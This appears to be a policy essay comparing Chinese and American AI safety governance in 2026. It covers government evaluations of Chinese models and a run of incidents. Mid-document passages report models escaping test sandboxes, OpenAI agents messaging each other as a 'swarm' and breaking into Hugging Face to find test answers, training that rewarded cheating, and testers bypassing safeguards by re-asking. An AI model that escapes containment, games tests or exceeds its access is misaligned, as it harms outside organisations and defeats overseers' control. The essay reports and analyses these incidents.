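In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Most of the binding rules are not about loss of control.

China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which calls the country's system the most extensive and burdensome in the world. Companies must vet their training data and models thoroughly before release. The rules first protected censorship and now also cover labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses. Chen Yuli reports that companies had filed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025. Rules on humanlike chatbots, which cover emotional dependence and the protection of minors, took effect in July 2026. American companies face no federal equivalent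 in several of these areas.

Guidelines on agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 come closer to addressing frontier risk. According to the Straits Times, they direct developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But an instruction to get better is hard to enforce unless somebody also sets a standard for developers to meet.

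Companies have no legal duty to follow the governance framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, accepted this in a state television interview that the news site 杭州网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but said that regulators can use the framework as a standard when they supervise companies. In China that may be a strong incentive to comply, since a company that annoys the CAC may find its next filing harder. But the regulator is still free to ignore the passages on deception and escape.

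Officials have been fairly open about the gap. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said that China still urgently needed routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. His remarks appeared in a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), three days after version 3.0 of the framework came out. Chen Yuli complained that China has plenty of rules but that outsiders can rarely verify what developers do in practice.

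This is partly because some Chinese experts have seen extreme AI risks as less urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Li Yong, a finance researcher, similarly told Chen Yuli in an interview that extreme risks were further away because Chinese models trailed the best foreign ones. That reasoning became less convincing in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government testing environment.

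The China AI Safety and Development Association has not filled the gap. It was launched in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at its centre. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

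The China AI Safety and Development Association's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. It also imposed no requirements on developers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, even though it hoped to influence Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues thought that its experts were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

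### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that China neglects AI safety is hardest to defend if it means that the government does not care. Its standards committee has told Chinese companies, in Chinese, about models that disable their own shutdown scripts, which an indifferent government would have little reason to do. This is stronger evidence of concern than Ding's and Xi's speeches at international conferences, where both had foreign audiences to impress.

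Beijing puts political security and growth ahead of frontier safety, but that alone does not make China the more reckless country. The White House puts winning the AI race ahead of safety, and Chinese regulators check models before release far more systematically than American regulators do, though many of the checks are for the wrong things.

The best-supported charge against China is weak enforcement on frontier risk. A Chinese company must show the CAC that its chatbot will not endanger national unity, but it does not appear to have any comparable duty to show that its agent will stay inside a test environment or obey an order to stop. The criticism is fair, but it does little to show that the United States does better, because American developers mostly lack such a duty too and submit their models to the Commerce Department's testing centre voluntarily.

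The claim that China neglects AI safety is a poor argument for giving up on restraint altogether. If an American company contains its AI agents properly, they are less likely to escape, whatever Chinese companies do. Regulation also doesn't necessarily make a country lose the AI race. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China largely caught up with the United States during four years of heavy AI rules, though Carnegie does not credit the rules for this.

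The argument is much stronger against a one-sided slowdown. Nothing Ding, Xi or Chen said commits China to match one, and Beijing rejected American calls to slow down in September 2026. China's position on safety may not be settled, though. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded around the May summit, said that Chinese leaders had put the subject up for discussion but "haven't made up their mind". Hart suggested judging their intentions by whom they send to future talks, and said she would take them more seriously if they sent technical experts.

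## US government tests of Chinese models in 2026

Between May and July 2026, CAISI published assessments of three more Chinese models: DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The assessments focused mostly on capability, particularly how far the models trailed the best American ones, whereas the most alarming numbers in CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek report had been about weak safeguards.

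### DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It had tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. The American models in the comparison were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

CAISI converted nine sets of scores into one lag by adapting item response theory, a method for scoring exams. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task is p = σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and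 GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. The closest American match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a lag of only two months. The scores below, rounded to whole percentages, help explain the difference. They include results for GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested later.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
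|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
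| Three mathematics contests | 96–100 | 92–95 | 90–93 | 96–97 | 96–99 |

V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in school-level competition mathematics, where every model scores close to full marks, so the tests can no longer separate them. It fell far behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The eight-month figure still depends on the mix of tests, because CAISI weighted its five fields equally.

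The report has no results for jailbreaking, hijacking or political slant, although all three had featured in 2025.

CAISI's cost comparison is open to criticism. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. But excluding the more expensive models hides most of DeepSeek's price advantage. Filtering by public benchmarks was also odd, since CAISI's main complaint about DeepSeek's own figures was that V4 Pro did worse on other tests. This filter could have excluded a cheap American model that matched V4 Pro on private tests.

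CAISI's choice makes sense for a customer who wants the cheapest model of roughly V4 Pro's quality, but it is less useful to someone already paying for a large American model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an idea of what the filter left out. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

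### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

This assessment did cover safeguards, but only after two chapters on capability. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times. But when CAISI asked it to work as an agent and develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, it refused none of the ten tasks. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal, which does little to stop criminals who don't mention their intent.

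GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the answers may have been wrong.

The hijacking results were better, with none of 31 public attacks working. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test addresses a weakness of the 2025 hijacking results, which came from standard attacks rather than ones tailored to each model.

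In the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' own filters on and added none to GLM-5.2, so the results compare the products, not the developers' safety training. The results also cannot be compared directly with R1-0528's 94% compliance in 2025, because CAISI used different questions. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that all Chinese developers neglect safeguards.

### Kimi K3 and the 32.2%

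Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, CAISI and the British institute, AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking.

The most widely repeated figure came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The score gives credit for partial progress, so 32.2% is not the share of targets that Kimi K3 broke into.

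ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 marks of progress, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI defines the score as the share of those marks that a model reaches across all the flaws. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20.

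The American average of 76.2% should be read with care, partly because the joint assessment does not name the models behind it. The best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier was 57.2%, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the average probably reflects newer models or a different set-up. GLM-5.2's score also rose between the two reports, from 21.4% to 24.4%. More importantly, the American models were tested with their system-level safeguards off, and the public does not get them in that form, whereas anyone with enough computers can run Kimi K3 as tested.

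The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven of ten. The network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses once someone had given it initial access.

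The assessment covers safeguards in a few lines. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, which is a real failing, but the assessment did not test jailbreaking, hijacking or biology. The testers called their work preliminary and said that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

### Why both a wide gap and a narrow one cause alarm

Shen wrote that the Kimi K3 results challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models, because a model that is bad at hacking is less dangerous in that respect. In 2025, however, Lutnick had cited DeepSeek's poor scores in a warning about foreign AI. In 2026, the alarm was about how good the Chinese models had become. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading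 American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that GLM-5.2 was as good as the "currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Chen and Soni. Washington was restricting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos at the time, which made that standard easier to meet. Even so, CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker at hacking than the publicly available Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

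AISI offers the best reason to worry about models that trail the frontier. It found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, while open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws before everyone has similar abilities. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who got round V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

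This is a good argument for caution about open weights from any country, but a weaker argument that Chinese labs are reckless. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone who is alarmed by both a large gap and a small one can't cite the gap's size as evidence for either alarm. They need to say what the model can do, who can get it and what prevents misuse.

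### Kimi K3 gets out of a test environment

On 6 August 2026, the American cybersecurity research company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox while the company was testing its hacking skills. The sandbox was an isolated environment meant to keep the model off the internet. The British institute had designed it as part of Inspect, its free testing toolkit, but was not running the test. Kimi K3 used its access to look up answers on public sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and did not attack anyone, according to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) ("Kimi K3 Has Lost Control Too: Star-Pupil AI Escapes Sandbox Just to Find the Answers"), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

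Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that missing guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). His remark confuses a control problem with a dangerous capability, and Kimi K3 had just failed to complete a top-level exploit in 41 attempts.

Singer acknowledged a hole in the sandbox but argued that a model with proper guardrails would not have used it. According to 量子位, AISI rejected Frontier's account of the sandbox as "inaccurate and irresponsible" because users have to configure Inspect for their own needs and the institute publishes instructions for doing so. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) also describes a dispute over both the model's guardrails and the sandbox's configuration. Both sides may be partly right,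 because a badly configured sandbox explains how Kimi K3 could get out but not why it looked for the answers to its own test.

Under the federal guidance, this could count as a control incident, since nobody told the model to leave. It was mild compared with other incidents that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently reported that their models had got out of test environments, and The Straits Times notes that those American models went on to hack outside organisations.

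The causes varied. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out, whereas Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their tests to the internet. Martin thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. The people running the tests were responsible for that failure, and they were American in Kimi K3's case.

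Frontier warned that other strong reasoning models could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. AISI had already provided evidence for this in July, when it reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations by doing something off limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), by the London research institute Chatham House, argued that where such models were built reveals little about the problem.

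### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

By late July, Chinese progress had prompted new threats from the Trump administration and accusations of intellectual property theft, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration still supported open-source models, but that he threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that illicitly train on American models' outputs. In August, Reuters reported that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose a side in AI, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

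Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, responded in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. Cai said that a ban was still under discussion, but that Washington could achieve much the same result without announcing one. It could put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, or stop American firms from hosting Chinese models. Procurement rules, legal liability and security advisories would make the models riskier and more expensive to use.

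Cai argued that this could produce the outcome Washington most fears. Chinese companies are trying to catch up with closed American models, but under more pressure they might instead put their effort into a worldwide ecosystem of open models, where American companies have less of an advantage. But Cai cautioned that pressure would raise costs first, and could leave China further behind if companies merely duplicated one another's work. Cai also noted that Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report that Kimi K3 trails the best closed American models, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a ban.

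A ban on hosting Kimi K3 would not keep it from criminals, because Moonshot has published the model's weights and a criminal can run a private copy whatever the rules for American cloud companies. Businesses that obeyed the ban would lose a cheap model. They would also avoid its weaknesses, which is a reasonable aim for a bank or a government agency, but security rules that apply to all models, regardless of origin, could achieve the same thing.

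Cai thought the two governments could agree on how to test models without sharing their technology. Cai wanted common methods for testing, among other things, whether agents depart from human objectives while carrying out a task. The cases of Kimi K3 and the American models had just shown why such methods would be useful to both countries.

### The testing centre stops publishing

In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had just assigned classified testing of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

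The halt took time and was only partial. CAISI released assessments of two Chinese models, one of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and one of Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST still features the GLM-5.2 assessment as news on the page for the centre, now called CAISSI.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for publication to resume. In his letter, he praised the DeepSeek research for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In early August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026).

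Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the most detailed questions. In a 13 August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) asked why the White House had blocked CAISI's reports and removed its leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, served as director for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, because it had reportedly stopped publishing those results even though Trump's AI Action Plan calls for such research.

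Khanna cited the Kimi K3 escape and asked how the department would ensure that future PRC models "do not cause similar cyber-incidents". The letter does not mention that American models had also escaped and had done more damage, so a reader would think the problem was specific to Chinese models.

A House committee advanced a bill in June that would give the centre more protection by writing it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate draft would have authorised $100 million for it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

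That figure comes from an Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the centre answers to NIST's director, who was also its acting head. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

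Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, and the published reports include findings that a propagandist would have left out, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. A laboratory in Paris or Singapore can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests on it, but it can't repeat the tests of closed American models, because CAISI ran those with safeguards off, which requires the developers' cooperation. Foreign readers therefore have to trust CAISI for the American results, and CAISI's duties include promoting American dominance of AI standards.

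The administration has also withheld its own testing rules. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If CAISI resumes publishing only about Chinese models, foreign governments will have good reason to suspect that it is withholding unflattering results for American models. Cai already counts security advisories among the tools for pushing Chinese models out of the market. The British institute's separate measurements are therefore more persuasive abroad, and they support CAISI's main finding that Chinese models trail American ones in hacking, although by a shrinking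 margin.

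## The Hugging Face intrusion and Chinese criticism of American commercial racing

American officials had based their case against Chinese developers mainly on laboratory tests. In July 2026, Chinese commentators were able to write about a real break-in for which an American company was responsible.

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test.

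### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full capabilities, the company had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside it and used that flaw to get online. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them.

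The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI traced most of the activity to a research model that it never planned to release. Agents running on this model had separate tasks but found a way to leave one another messages and began to divide up the work, sometimes calling themselves a "swarm". One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others read the messages and refused to take part.

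OpenAI found some of the causes in its own work. During training, the model had increasingly tried to cheat, for example by searching for hidden files, and the training had rewarded it for doing so. Many of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

The agents gained access to many systems but took fairly little. Hugging Face found that they had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and saw no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to concern the test,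 though they also read some records of search queries. OpenAI adds that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, used four accounts on four other services, and later took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI could have caught this earlier. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of that finding. The company had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

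This was a control incident under the American federal guidance, since nobody told the agents to attack an outside company. It fell short of full loss of control because people stopped it. Hugging Face shut the agents out, but OpenAI did not begin halting the tests until 19 July, ten days after the intrusion began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. Hugging Face did not treat this as an argument against safeguards, but it advised other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

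Schneier, who writes about computer security, wrote that if the agent had been a Chinese company's model, "this would be an international crisis". He is probably right, since Representative Khanna was worried enough by Kimi K3's much milder escape to raise it with the Commerce Department.

### The incidents that followed

Chinese media also picked up four later disclosures:

- Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during tests, two of which had not noticed, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.
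- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company during a test and changed its internal systems, according to Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.
- Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords, as Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported.
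- OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions, and it paused training of its latest models within hours, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

An outside evaluator called Irregular worked on the tests in three of the four cases, those involving Anthropic, Meta and Google, so these failures may not have been independent. Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security problems as the others. Gemini's task was to break into a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The internet connection was on by mistake, as it had been in the Meta and Anthropic tests.

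Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). But OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was real and carried on for days.

### Four Chinese articles

Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* published Zhong Yan's commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?", 2026). Zhong compared the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong did not think the agents meant any harm. Zhong thought the danger was that a capable system pursuing a narrow goal can take thousands of small steps that each look safe but together lead to an outcome its designers never imagined.

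Most of the commentary treats this as everyone's problem. Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and also presented the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun. Zhong asked the world's leading AI companies, which would include Chinese ones, to install guardrails and set clear limits on what agents may decide.

Zhong blamed the United States in a single sentence near the end, writing that Europe regulates AI so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, and that the Hugging Face incident was proof. One accident cannot prove that much about a country's policy. To connect the two, Zhong would have had to show that a rule Washington declined to make would have prevented the intrusion.

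*Global Times* took up the theme on 11 September, after an American researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had earlier worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Liu Haoran reported in the paper that Coxon accused both companies of ignoring safety to beat each other and of gambling with human lives. In Liu's Chinese version, Coxon also wrote that AI developers believe the technology will wipe out humanity before 2030.

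Evan Hubinger, the colleague whom Liu quoted in support, was less certain. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate is alarming from someone in the industry, but much weaker than a prediction of extinction by 2030.

Liu added little opinion beyond describing competition among American technology companies as having no bottom line. Liu drew on reporting from the Associated Press, *WIRED*, Axios and *Forbes*, and included American efforts to respond. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for AI, said his party was drafting legislation too. Liu's readers would also have learned that companies find it hard to stop because each expects a rival to overtake it if it slows down alone.

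Xinhua published its "reckless front-runner" commentary on 19 September, the day after Google's confirmation. The commentator listed accidents and accused American companies of hypocrisy, saying they had preached safety while quietly dropping promises to hold back models whose risks they could not manage, and had lobbied Washington to delay regulation. The commentator named no company or document for either charge, but also mentioned complaints from Mistral and others that American rivals use safety worries to shut out competitors.

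The commentator's least careful example is "hackers using Anthropic's Claude to crack OpenAI's own defenses". A *Straits Times* headline about what seems to be the same event attributes it to researchers. If they were security researchers looking for weaknesses, the episode is much weaker evidence of an industry out of control.

The commentary differs most from the *Qiushi* piece in its remedy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, but the commentator rejected a "global timeout" as unfair because America already leads in computing power and algorithms and has profited from them, while most countries are only starting to catch up. The commentator argued that America should slow down first because it is furthest ahead and takes the most risk.

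China Daily's *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026), by Li Yang, came out on 28 September, two days after OpenAI's pause made news. It has the most developed economic argument of the four. Li wrote that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic "reward scale, speed and market share", whereas safety engineering costs money, delays releases and may expose weaknesses. Li described the institutions that should manage the consequences as fragmented and mostly voluntary, and worried that large companies would help to write safety rules that only they could afford to follow.

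Li's proposals would suit any country with advanced AI companies. They include independent testing, prompt disclosure of serious incidents, liability for negligence and emergency shutdown mechanisms. Li also called for international cooperation and did not ask the United States to slow down alone.

Put together, the articles make the following argument:

1. Investors reward AI companies for moving fast.
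2. Safety work costs money and time, so competition pushes companies to do less of it.
3. Washington leaves the companies to police themselves.
4. Accidents follow, as at Hugging Face.
5. The United States, which is ahead and has had the accidents, should slow down first.

None of the four writers made the whole argument. Li gave most of the first three steps, Zhong connected American policy to the intrusion, and only the Xinhua commentator drew the conclusion.

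These writers differed on where the danger lies. Zhong and Li described a risk in the technology itself, although their examples of bad practice were American. Liu reported a threat to all of humanity from two American companies. The Xinhua commentator came closest to confining the problem to the United States, insisting that the country in front, "not the rest of the world", needed to brake.

### The American military

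Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Chinese officials had accused the United States of recklessness with military AI. On 11 March 2026, journalists asked Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's Defence Ministry, about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

Jiang replied that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes accountability in war and risks "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) reported that Jiang also warned that the world of *The Terminator* could one day come true. Unlike the four articles, Jiang's remarks stated the government's position.

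Some of Jiang's complaints have little to do with loss of control. The objection to using AI to violate another country's sovereignty, for example, concerns what people order the machine to do. Jiang also stated a general rule that weapon systems must remain under human control, which would apply to Chinese forces too. But Xinhua's report of the remarks includes no specific limit that China's military had accepted.

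The dispute behind the question, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, does not fit well with a story about greedy companies, because the company wanted limits on the use of its AI and the government punished it for them. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026), an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, also notes that Washington told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products.

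Li's account of the dispute in *China Daily* was better than a simple attack on Silicon Valley because it showed that a company can lose government business over its safety restrictions. Pressure to drop them can therefore come from the state as well as from investors. But slowing commercial AI development would not settle what an army may do with the models it already has.

A week before Jiang spoke, a Chinese television reporter asked about American plans to use AI to search China's power grids for weaknesses. The reporter quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plans a response to China's "lack of guardrails". That person was using China's supposed carelessness to justify a riskier use of AI. Mao Ning of China's Foreign Ministry replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Foreign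 Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

### How well the argument holds up

The first three steps are largely right, and much of the evidence for them comes from American sources. A *New York Times* report described companies putting speed and profit ahead of safety, and 凤凰网's *AI末日论甚嚣尘上，美科技巨头为何管不住AI？* (2026) ("AI Doom Talk Is Rampant. Why Can't America's Tech Giants Control AI?") relayed it to Chinese readers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead whose nonprofit assesses AI companies, said that almost all the companies it had examined lacked basic precautions. OpenAI also confirmed that safety is expensive, writing that its response to the intrusion came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

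But the same researchers told the newspaper that companies may be doing their best and still find the systems hard to control, which complicates the charge of greed. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that companies underestimate how hard it is to align smarter systems with human interests, and compared using AI to control AI with using chimpanzees to control humans. If that is correct, less competitive companies would have more time to work on the problem, but they would still face it, as would Chinese companies.

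It is harder to show that commercial pressure caused the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was running a safety test to find out how dangerous its models were before deciding what safeguards they needed. A company that never ran such tests would have avoided this accident, but might later have released a dangerous model without knowing it.

OpenAI had good reason to reduce the model's refusals, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But that does not excuse the missing monitors, because OpenAI could have watched the agents without making them less capable. Haste may be the reason it did not, as the Chinese writers would expect, but OpenAI gives no reason in its account, and poor coordination between teams would fit the evidence equally well.

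The companies also deserve some credit for their disclosures. OpenAI published a long description of its failures, including an early warning it had missed, and invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour and publish separately. Anthropic found its three cases in a review begun after OpenAI's announcement, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests*. Chinese commentators would have had much less to draw on without these disclosures.

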